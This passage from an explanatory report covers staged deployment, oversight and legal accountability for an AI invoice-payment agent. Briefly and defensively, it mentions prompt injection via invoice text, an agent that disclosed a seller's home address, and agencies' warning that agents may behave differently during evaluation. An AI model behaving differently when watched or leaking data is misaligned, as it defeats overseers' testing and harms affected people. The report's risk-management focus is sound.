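Most of the invoice agent's actions leave something behind even after a rollback.

| Action | What the company can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a wrong entry | Reverse it | Little, if nobody has acted on it |
| Deletes a record | Restore it from a backup | Gaps for work done since the backup |
| Pays a fraudster | Ask the bank to recall the money | The loss, if the fraudster has already moved the money |
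| Sends an email | Send a correction | The recipient's copy and anything they did because of it |
| Leaks data | Change passwords and keys | Names, addresses, prices and anything else that it can't change |

A disclosure can cause harm quickly, and stopping the agent afterwards does not undo it. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent gave a Facebook Marketplace buyer the seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge.

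Switching off the source of a leak doesn't remove the copies either. Human Resources Director's *Meta Muse AI stops sharing feature as corporate leaks exposed* (2026) reports that Meta stopped a feature for sharing Muse chats in October 2026, but that researchers found thousands of shared chats in public internet records, some containing data on employees' absences. A company in this position can ask archives and search engines to delete their copies, but it can't find every private copy.

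A company can gain some time to cancel an agent's emails and payments by delaying their release. If software holds emails for 15 minutes and releases small payments once a day at 4 p.m., a stop at 3 p.m. cancels that day's payments. Suppliers will hardly notice the delay. It is only useful if something checks the queue in the meantime, such as a rule that compares each account number with the register or a clerk who looks through the list before 4 p.m.

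## Widening the system's powers in stages

Holding payments until 4 p.m. gives staff a few hours to find a mistake. A company can give them weeks by starting the agent with few powers and adding more only when its record justifies them. An invoice agent that only writes drafts will misread as many invoices as one that can pay them, but the clerk can delete the faulty drafts.

### What the six agencies advise

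In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and Britain. They wrote it for governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure.

The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They recommend deploying an agent in phases, with a restricted set of actions at first and more access and independence in each later phase. People should oversee the agent throughout, and continuous evaluation should determine when to widen its powers and when to take them back after a failure. The agencies advise organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency until standards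 and testing methods mature. In the accounts department, that would mean keeping the 4 p.m. release even if some suppliers want their money sooner.

Taken literally, the restriction to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out much of the invoice agent's work, since bank details are sensitive and payments are risky. A company that follows the advice strictly would let the agent do no more than prepare drafts, if it used the agent at all. Yet the agencies also explain how to control high-impact actions, so they evidently expect some organisations to go beyond that restriction.

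A company also needs to review the system's powers regularly after granting them. In the agencies' story of the procurement agent, the company checked the agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents later came to rely on its output, which made a takeover more damaging than it would have been on the first day.

### Scales of autonomy

Several scales describe the steps from a simple assistant to an independent agent, but they measure different things. The guidance from the SANS Institute and Amazon Web Services (AWS) has four stages. AWS's *Agentic security* describes a progression from basic chat agents to groups of agents that delegate work to each other, with each stage keeping all the security requirements of the earlier ones. Help Net Security adds that prompt injection is already a threat at the first stage, before the agent has any tools. These stages help a security team plan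 its controls as the company's systems become more complicated, but they are less useful to a finance manager who wants to know which decisions are still hers to make.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their five levels on the user's role.

| Level | The user's role | In the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | The clerk asks the agent to read one invoice |
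| 2. Collaborator | Shares planning and work, and can take over | The clerk and the agent divide the day's invoices |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads | The agent asks how to treat a part-delivery |
| 4. Approver | Removes obstacles and signs off consequential actions | The manager approves the payments |
| 5. Observer | Watches, and can only switch the agent off | The agent pays, and the manager reads the log |

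Feng and his co-authors treat autonomy as a design decision, since the same model can work at any of these levels. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools the agent can use. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy but little agency.

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* makes the same distinction but combines the two in a single scale of four scopes. In the first scope of its example, an agent only suggests a meeting time. In the second, it books the meeting once the user approves, and in the third, it books without asking. In the fourth, it starts by itself when a meeting summary shows that people have agreed to meet again.

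The invoice agent fits badly on a combined scale because it starts when an email arrives, as in the highest scope, even if it can only write a draft. Setting a level for each type of action makes more sense. The agent might search the purchase orders freely, need approval for payments and have no power over bank details. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* likewise recommends widening autonomy one operation or workflow at a time.

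### Six stages for the invoice agent

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that agents should earn greater autonomy through demonstrated reliability. To apply this, a company has to decide in advance what counts as reliable. The table gives one possible set of criteria for the invoice agent. The figures are examples, and each company would need to adjust them to the losses it can afford.

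| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company measures | What allows promotion | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Offline tests | Process stored invoices in a copy of the accounts | Errors by type; planted attacks that succeed | Error rate within the limit on new cases | A serious error that nobody can explain: the company redesigns the agent or gives it up |
| 2. Shadow mode | Read live invoices, while software records its requests without carrying them out | Disagreements with the clerk, and who was right | No more errors than the clerk over 3,000 invoices, including a month-end | A type of error that the tests missed |
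| 3. Drafts only | Create draft entries | Corrections; time per draft; planted errors that the clerk catches | Few corrections, from a clerk who catches at least 90% of planted errors | Rising corrections, or a clerk who stops catching planted errors |
| 4. Payments with approval | Add payments to a batch that the finance manager releases | Rejections, and errors that someone finds later | No proposed payment to a wrong payee in 3,000; a successful stop drill | A wrong payment that reaches the bank |
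| 5. Small payments alone | Pay matched invoices of up to £500, within £5,000 a day | Daily comparison with the bank; audits; supplier complaints | Six months without an unexplained payment | Any successful attack, or any payment to an account outside the register |
| 6. Wider limits | Pay up to £2,000 each, within £20,000 a day | The same, plus savings compared with exposure | No further stage; the manager reviews the limits each quarter | The same, or savings too small to justify the exposure |

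At every stage, the finance manager reviews the first payment to a new payee. AWS expects some boundaries to be permanent because certain consequences are unacceptable however well the agent has performed. The ban on editing bank details is a good candidate for a permanent boundary.

**Offline tests.** *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends running complete workflows in an environment that closely resembles the real one, where failures are much cheaper to fix. *READY or Not* (2026) presents a method for choosing how much oversight an agent needs. A program looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the company's limits on risk. The company then freezes that policy and tests it on cases that were not used to choose it. Separate cases are needed because staff could adjust the rules until they catch every error in last year's invoices, and the rules could still miss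 errors in next year's.

Feng and his co-authors suggest a related test. The agent first attempts the tasks without help, and a person then becomes more involved with each round until the agent reaches the pass mark. The company would learn how much help the agent needs, as well as how often it fails.

Even a large archive can have gaps. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) analysed a real company's records from purchase to payment and found too little evidence about some decisions on what to do next, although the records seemed to cover the process well. An archive might, for example, contain hundreds of part-deliveries but hardly any in which the supplier then cancelled the rest of the order. The company can write test cases for these situations or have the agent pass them to the clerk.

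In **shadow mode**, the agent works on real cases while people still do the work themselves, so the company can compare the results. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which sets out a 90-day plan for small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow mode the most important discipline. It can reveal missing data, unnecessary escalations, problems with prompt injection and corrections that employees make without telling anyone.

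The clerk should make each decision without seeing the agent's answer. Suppose the two handle the same 3,000 invoices and disagree on 40. A supervisor examines those 40 and finds that the agent was wrong on 10 and the clerk on 30. If they were equally accurate, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The supervisor has compared them by checking 40 invoices instead of 3,000. This comparison misses mistakes they both made, so the auditor should also check a sample of the invoices they agreed on.

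Shadow mode can't test everything. If the agent would have emailed a supplier a question, nobody learns how the supplier would have replied or what the agent would have done with the answer.

**Drafts and approvals.** Once people see the agent's work before deciding, their agreement is weaker evidence that the agent is right, because they may be following it. AWS recommends recording what the agent proposed, what the person decided and what happened. The record of what happened is the most valuable here because it can reveal mistakes that the agent and the person both made. For example, a supplier might complain that a payment the agent proposed and the finance manager approved was a duplicate.

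*CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, advises most companies to start with agents that only retrieve and summarise information or that prepare actions for approval. Many companies could reasonably stay at this stage, because an agent that reads, matches and drafts already does most of the repetitive work.

In Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI requires rethink of cloud security strategy*, Neha Rungta, director of applied science at AWS, suggests setting the limit for payments without approval by asking how large a refund one would let a support agent make alone, for instance $100 or $200. *The Integrator Advantage* lists autonomous payment among the uses to avoid, though it recommends reports on unusual invoices as a pilot project.

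That advice is worth considering because letting the agent make small payments without review saves fairly little. Suppose that in stage 5 it makes 20 payments a day alone, averaging £250, and that reviewing each would cost £1. The company saves about £5,000 over 250 working days. In stage 6, the agent makes 40 payments a day averaging £500, and the company saves £10,000. But the most it could lose between Friday evening and Monday morning, a period that includes parts of four days and so four daily caps, rises from £20,000 to £80,000. The wider limits therefore save another £5,000 a year and put another £60,000 at risk. Assuming a loss of the full amount is equally likely under both sets of limits, widening them is worthwhile only if the probability of that loss is below about 8% a year.

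### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the agent gets fewer than one invoice in 1,000 wrong. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 invoices without an error, or 15 working days at 200 invoices a day.

The agent can still qualify after one error, but it needs a longer record. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the expected number of errors in *n* invoices would be λ = *n*/1,000. The chance of at most one error is about e^(−λ) × (1 + λ), which falls to 5% when λ is 4.74. The company therefore needs about 4,740 invoices with no more than one error.

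| Errors found | Invoices needed | Working days at 200 a day | Working days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 15 | 150 |
| 1 | 4,740 | 24 | 237 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 32 | 315 |

The company should choose one row before the trial starts. An agent with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing any one of these tests. If the company instead starts with 3,000 invoices, extends the trial to 4,740 after one error and then to 6,300 after two, the agent's chance of passing rises to about 9%.

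A trial that allows no errors can also reject good agents. An agent that makes an error every 2,000 invoices, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 without an error. For an agent that makes an error every 10,000 invoices, the chance is 74%. If the company instead plans a trial of 4,740 invoices and allows one error, that agent's chance of passing rises to 92%.

A small business that receives 20 invoices a day would need about seven months to complete even the shortest trial, and the vendor may well have changed the model by then. Such a business can't realistically collect this evidence itself, so it should keep having a person approve every payment unless the vendor can supply results from very similar customers.

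Like repeated attacks on the same scenario, repeated invoices from one supplier add little evidence, so a trial with 300 suppliers may be closer to a test of 300 invoice layouts than of every invoice processed. Errors that the reviewer misses also weaken the result. If a reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors and finds none in *n* cases, the upper bound on the error rate rises to 3/(*c* × *n*). For 3,000 payments, the bound is 1.1 errors per 1,000 payments if the reviewer catches 90% of errors, and about 7.4 per 1,000 at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers. An accounts department with an inattentive reviewer could therefore widen a poor agent's powers because the reviewer found no errors.

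At 200 invoices a day, an error rate of one in 1,000 means one wrong invoice every five working days. IT Brew's *AI agents in the tech stack need a diversity of management tactics* reports that Bice, an AWS vice-president speaking about a new product that uses mathematical proofs to check agents, said even 99.9% correct isn't good enough. He has a product to sell, but he is right about choosing who receives the money, although 99.9% would be excellent for draft entries that a clerk reads. Showing that fewer than one payment in 10,000 goes to the wrong payee would take about 30,000 payments, or 150 working days at 200 a day. Taking the account number only from the supplier register protects the company from the first day.

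### When the model, prompt or tools change

A clean record applies only to the combination of model, prompt and tools that produced it. A new model may handle the same invoice differently, and a small change to the prompt can affect cases nobody had in mind. Feng and his co-authors propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate its certificate. AWS recommends repeating evaluations after model updates, since changes to models, prompts and tools can all introduce new failures.

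A model that is better on average can still make an agent worse. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that some teams ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break their workflows. Reviewers also adapt to a model's usual errors. If the old model often misread dates but never amounts, a clerk checking its work may have learned to check only the dates. A new model that makes half as many errors, all of them in the amounts, could then cost the company more.

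The company can reduce the work of retesting by running stored invoices through the old and new versions. If their outputs differ on 60 of 3,000 invoices, the clerk needs to check only those 60 for new errors. The result is less convincing if the developers used the same invoices to improve the prompt. This test also can't show how suppliers would respond to different emails, so a short period in shadow mode is still useful.

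Frequent updates could keep the agent in shadow mode most of the time. If the vendor changed the model every month and each change required 15 working days in shadow mode, the agent would spend about 70% of its working days there. The company could ask the vendor to keep the model fixed for, say, six months. It could also adjust each retest to the size of the change. A new sentence in a standard email might need only a replay, while a new model would need a replay and a week in shadow mode. If the company adds a tool for disputing invoices, the agent could start by drafting disputes for the clerk while keeping its existing powers over payments.

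### What organisations do in practice

The most detailed evidence on how companies limit their agents comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They based their main results on 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of these, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows that people had laid out in advance. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict checks before anything reached production.

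However, the invoice agent could take an invoice from the mailbox to the payment batch in fewer than ten steps, so the fact that most agents had short runs doesn't mean they were closely supervised. The length of a run matters less than what happens at the end of it.

Several of the interviewed teams had used stages similar to the early ones for the invoice agent. They released agents inside their own companies first, where errors did less damage and experts were nearby. Some agents could only read data and write reports for engineers. Others could make changes, but the changes had to pass checks in an isolated environment before they reached the live system. For agents used outside the company, teams fixed the sequence of actions and required approval at critical steps.

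The same study found that 74% of systems relied on people to evaluate the agent's work. Only 31 respondents answered that question, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 86%. Only 39% had compared the agent with an alternative such as ordinary software or people, and 15 of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal set of test cases. Unless a company compares the agent with its clerks, it can't tell whether an error rate of one in 1,000 is better or worse than theirs.

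Pan and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks, and companies with failed projects had less reason to take part. They caution against treating their percentages as fixed measures of how common each practice is. Agents have also improved a great deal since 2025, so companies may now allow longer runs.

Newer surveys suggest that people still check most of what agents do, though the evidence is weaker. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. In large companies, about half of agent projects were still trials or pilots, and people verified 69% of agents' decisions. That figure doesn't measure how careful the checks were. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which 74% of companies expected to use agents at least moderately within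 two years, but only 21% said they had mature governance for them.

Official statistics cover AI in general rather than agents. The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* reports that the share of British businesses with ten or more employees using AI rose from 12% to 35% between 2023 and 2026. According to the ONS, Britain's statistics office, the average number of AI technologies per user changed little in that time. Many companies have therefore started using AI but don't yet use it for much. This could reflect a cautious rollout or a lack of suitable tasks.

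Some companies let each user decide when to give the system more autonomy. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes a coding agent whose users start by confirming every file edit and command, then switch to autonomous mode as their confidence grows. Their code still goes through test environments before it reaches customers, so switching too early has limited consequences. An accounts department has no such check after it makes a payment. Confidence is also a poor criterion there, because a clerk who has approved hundreds of harmless payments will feel confident whether or not she would notice a harmful one.

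### What a quiet pilot can hide

A pilot may end without a security incident because nobody attacked it. Suppose the company receives 20 malicious invoices a year. It should expect only 1.2 in a 15-day trial, and there is a 30% chance that none arrive. If none do, processing 3,000 clean invoices would provide strong evidence about ordinary errors but almost none about fraud.

Promoting an agent can also change how often people attack it. An agent in shadow mode can't pay anyone, so a fraudster gains nothing by fooling it. Once it can make payments, the fraudster has a reason to study it. Because attacks were less profitable in the early stages, the company can't assume that the attack rate recorded then will stay the same.

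The company can partly compensate by attacking its own agent each time before widening its powers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such exercises, as well as testing at different levels of autonomy and with different tools. The testers should adapt their invoices to the agent's current version. But the agencies warn that existing evaluations may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. A failed attack is therefore only weak evidence for raising a payment limit.

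Rare events cause a similar problem even without an attacker. A trial or audit of 3,000 invoices will probably miss an event that occurs once in 10,000, such as two suppliers merging and sending invoices under each other's names. Staff can write test cases for some of these events. For the others, the company has to rely on its payment limits.

Strict limits can also hide how useful an agent could be. In shadow mode, the agent saves no time, and the company pays for both the clerk and the software. A manager who judges the pilot by hours saved would cancel it. Estimating the eventual saving from the trial records is fairer. If 160 of the 200 daily invoices match without difficulty and each takes the clerk three minutes, the agent could save at most eight hours a day, minus the time spent checking its work.

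*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* reports a Gartner forecast that organisations will cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of uncontrolled costs, unproven value or inadequate risk control. Some of those cancellations will be sensible, but it is a mistake to give an agent more powers early because the project needs to show a saving. The finance manager, rather than the project's sponsor, should therefore decide when to raise the agent's limits.

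### Choosing not to deploy an agent

Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, said in December 2026 that customers wanted data privacy and cybersecurity concerns solved before they built agents, and that unpredictable costs kept some from ever deploying one, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). Waiting is reasonable when the likely saving is small or the company can't afford the worst loss. Meanwhile, though, the clerks continue to make their own mistakes and spend their time on routine work.

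A company may also be able to remove the work instead of automating it. Reducing or eliminating low-value processes, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest, may carry less risk than giving them to an agent. In the accounts department, large suppliers could submit invoices as structured data that ordinary software matches with the orders. For regular deliveries, the company could agree to pay from its own order and delivery records, without an invoice.

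Suppose ten large suppliers send half of the 200 daily invoices and agree to one of these arrangements. A hundred invoices a day then bypass the mailbox, and no language model needs to read them. The case for an agent also weakens. The agent would have half as many invoices to process, a 3,000-invoice trial would take 30 working days instead of 15, and a larger share of the remaining invoices would be unusual ones that need a clerk anyway.

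## Who answers for the system and what the rules require

The finance manager may decide when to raise the agent's limits, but someone above her has to decide whether the company can afford the loss those limits allow. Often nobody makes that decision. The vendor supplies the agent, the IT department connects it and the accounts department uses it, and each may assume that another is managing the risk. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that accountability becomes diffuse when several parties handle different parts of an agent's life cycle.

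### Dividing the work

IMDA suggests dividing responsibility among four groups. Leaders set goals and permitted uses, product teams build and monitor the agent, security teams set basic protections and test them by attacking the system, and users follow the company's policies and report problems. Its example is PwC Singapore, where agents draft sections of internal reports. A "use case owner" answers for the system's responsible use, a risk team advises on controls, and the developers choose the model and manage updates. The specialist who needs the report checks the draft and approves it.

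A bad draft does little harm before the specialist reads it, but an agent that pays suppliers also needs someone who can stop it immediately and someone to investigate afterwards.

| Job | Who does it for the invoice agent | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the residual risk | Chief financial officer | Signs for the most the agent could lose under its limits, such as £80,000 over a weekend |
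| Sets the limits | Finance manager | Chooses payment caps and approval rules within that total |
| Applies the limits | Administrator | Changes permissions on the finance manager's written request; can't approve payments |
| Reviews | Clerk; finance manager for larger payments | Checks requests and telephones suppliers |
| Stops the agent | Clerk, finance manager or manager on call | Any one of them can suspend it without asking |
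| Investigates | Internal auditor | Reads the logs and reports to the chief financial officer |

The chief financial officer should sign for a specific amount of risk, because "we accept some risk" doesn't commit anyone to anything. She is also a better choice than the finance manager, who reviews the larger payments and could reduce her own workload by raising the threshold for review. The auditor also reports to someone other than the finance manager, because an investigation may find that the manager's limits were too loose. One person can stop the agent, but restarting it could take two, because restarting too early could do much more harm than stopping needlessly.

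The vendor has responsibilities too. Under the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers must tell the businesses that run their systems about any security threat they can't resolve, and those businesses must tell their users. Prompt injection is such a threat, so the company should tell the clerk, before she starts supervising the agent, that text in a PDF can mislead it. IMDA advises companies to settle security, performance guarantees and data protection in the contract, and to reconsider the deployment if it leaves gaps. For the invoice agent, the contract should also give the company access to the logs and require the vendor to give notice before changing the model.

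### What makes a reviewer's job real

A reviewer needs to understand both the software and the work it does. IMDA gives the example of people who have an agent write code but lack the engineering knowledge to judge whether the code is sound. Similarly, an administrator may understand the invoice agent very well but not know whether £8,400 is a plausible price for a delivery of castings, while the clerk may know at once.

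The clerk also needs the authority to say no. The law firm DLA Piper describes a checklist from the EU's data protection supervisor that covers whether operators may override or suspend an automated system, and whether they have training and a way to escalate problems. The firm warns that a policy may put a person "in the loop" while the workflow leaves her little time, information or practical authority. A good test is whether the clerk could hold a payment on the last day of the quarter when an email from the chief executive tells her to release it. Fraudsters often impersonate executives, so she needs to be able to refuse such a request.

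If the agent sends the finance manager 40 payments a day and a proper check takes three minutes, she needs two hours a day to review them. If she has only half an hour, she has 45 seconds for each payment, which is too little time to phone anyone. The company can send her fewer payments, train a second reviewer or accept that she will miss more bad payments. The chief financial officer should make that choice, because it changes the risk she has signed for.

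Saving employees work doesn't necessarily make the remaining work easy. Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said coding agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising the agents mentally demanding. A clerk who spends two hours checking instead of six hours typing may therefore be more tired than might be expected from the hours saved.

IMDA recommends auditing reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agent is nearly always right, so planted errors remain the better test.

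For high-risk actions, IMDA also suggests requiring reviewers to give a written reason before they approve or reject. The company might do better to require one only for approvals, because having to write a paragraph to reject a payment gives a busy reviewer a reason not to reject it.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The European Union has written many of these needs into law, but only for certain uses. Its AI Act sets the heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems and divides those duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

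Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
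- intervene, or halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. More autonomous and riskier systems need stronger measures. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd.

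Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties doesn't match the causes of the problem. The provider has to make it possible for overseers to be aware of the bias, but over-reliance also depends on working conditions, which the deployer controls. A warning in the manual won't help a clerk who has 400 requests to approve in one morning. The experiments on approval fatigue and false hints also suggest that knowing about a danger does little to protect people from it.

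The deployer's main duty, set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*, is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The Act doesn't list time separately, but a reviewer without enough time seems to lack the necessary support. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that companies often point to an organisation chart as proof of oversight. Such a chart doesn't show whether the reviewer is able to do the job.

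Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for a company with a yearly audit, because the logs for a suspicious decision made ten months earlier may already be gone. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers must tell people when such a system helps make decisions about them.

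### Which business systems the Act covers, and from when

The high-risk list includes systems for employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The CV-scoring system from David C's example of prompt injection would be on it. The invoice agent would not, because matching invoices and paying suppliers is not a listed use. That could change if the company gave the agent another job, such as assessing the creditworthiness of sole traders, because judging individual people's credit is a listed use.

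Checking the reviewers could itself bring a company within the rules. IMDA suggests using data analytics to find reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so a company that used AI for this check might be using a high-risk system, even if the system its reviewers oversee is lower-risk. Counting how many planted errors reviewers catch would be unlikely to raise the same problem.

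The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU product rules, such as medical devices. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. National Law Review cautions companies against treating it as a general pause.

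Under a grace period, systems of a type that was lawfully on the market before the relevant date can also continue without the new obligations, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Vendors of LLM-based systems often replace the underlying model, and whether a new model counts as a significant change is likely to be disputed.

Article 4 requires every provider and deployer to take measures to support "AI literacy" among staff who work with AI systems. This duty already applies to the manufacturer if it operates in the EU, even though its invoice agent is not high-risk. Under the 2026 regulation, which softened the duty, companies need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Explaining prompt injection to the clerk would be a sensible part of complying.

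Standards may eventually explain in more practical detail what Article 14 requires. In July 2026, the British Standards Institution listed a draft European standard on human oversight, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

### Voluntary codes and financial supervisors

The UK government's code of January 2025 covers AI security in general and is voluntary, so its "shall" requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from a European telecommunications standards body, repeats most of the code's provisions almost word for word. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard. Adoption doesn't oblige any business to comply, though a customer or insurer could require compliance in a contract.

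Both texts say that developers and operators "should" keep the ability for people to oversee a system. They are stricter about companies that rely on this oversight to reduce risk, which "shall" design, verify and maintain technical measures that make it work. If the manufacturer lists the finance manager's approval among its safeguards, following the code means verifying that her approval actually stops bad payments. Both texts also acknowledge that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a company applies.

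ETSI warns that a business running someone else's system can be a deployer under the EU AI Act, but can also become a provider if it changes the system. For example, a company that buys a recruitment tool and rebuilds it to rank candidates differently should check whether it has also taken on the provider's duties.

IMDA's framework is also advice, but it specifically covers agents. It recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, but accepts that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale. A speech on financial regulation, quoted by the law firm Burges Salmon, similarly calls a person in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic".

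Singapore's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has gone further than IMDA. On 7 October 2026 it issued guidelines for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk management take effect on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle a year later, Digital Policy Alert reports. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* described the consultation draft as "supervisory expectations" that firms could apply in proportion to their size and risks.

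Departing from MAS guidelines is not an offence in itself, but MAS can take it into account when judging how well a firm manages its risks. Fintech News Singapore describes an accompanying framework for agents that covers how actions are authorised, when a person becomes involved and what the firm records about consequential decisions. The firm has to decide the same things when it designs the invoice agent's approval gate.

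According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans no rules specific to AI and expects firms to manage the risks under existing rules. Those rules are binding. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, named individuals are accountable for defined areas of a firm's business and must be able to show that they took reasonable steps. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the FCA would use this regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing involving AI agents.

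Finn, Stringer and Nakvi point out in *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far?* that the regime has never required senior managers to do everything personally, so delegating work to an agent fits it fairly well. It is less clear what counts as a reasonable step when an email can mislead the agent. In January 2026, a committee of British MPs criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on the assurance it expects from senior managers.

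| Rules | Who they concern | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | All providers and deployers in its scope | Binding now |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK senior managers regime | Regulated financial firms | Binding now |
| MAS guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisor's expectations, from October 2027 |
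| UK government code and ETSI standard | Developers and operators of AI systems | Voluntary, unless a contract requires them |
| IMDA framework | Organisations that deploy agents | Advice |

The joint guidance from the six security agencies is also advisory, so a manufacturer that uses an invoice agent has few binding duties written for AI. Ordinary contract and negligence law still applies to the manufacturer.

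### When the system gets it wrong

The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

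Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected the idea because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the correct policy on another page that the chatbot had linked to. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the website was more reliable than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

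The decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. But Air Canada had not explained how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on it, so the reasoning applies just as easily to a language model.

Two weeks later, a regional court in Kiel, Germany, came to a similar conclusion about a business-information website. The site's software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator said the process was fully automated, but the court held the operator responsible because it had chosen to publish information this way.

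Vendors may also be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied to many employers. Workday argued that it was not the employer. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for older applicants to join a collective claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated.

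The manufacturer would probably find it just as hard to deny responsibility for what its invoice agent does. If the agent promises a supplier early payment by email, the supplier may be entitled to rely on the promise. If the agent pays a fraudster £8,400 for invoice 4711, the manufacturer will usually still owe Harlow Castings the money.

The company may try to recover the money from the vendor, but software contracts often limit what a vendor has to pay. Suppose the limit is one year's fees, or £12,000. If the company lost £80,000 over a weekend, it would bear at least £68,000 of that before any recovery from the bank or an insurer. The chief financial officer needs to know that figure before she accepts the risk.

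### The person who takes the blame

Even if a company can't blame its software for a failure, it can still blame an employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this and developed it in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

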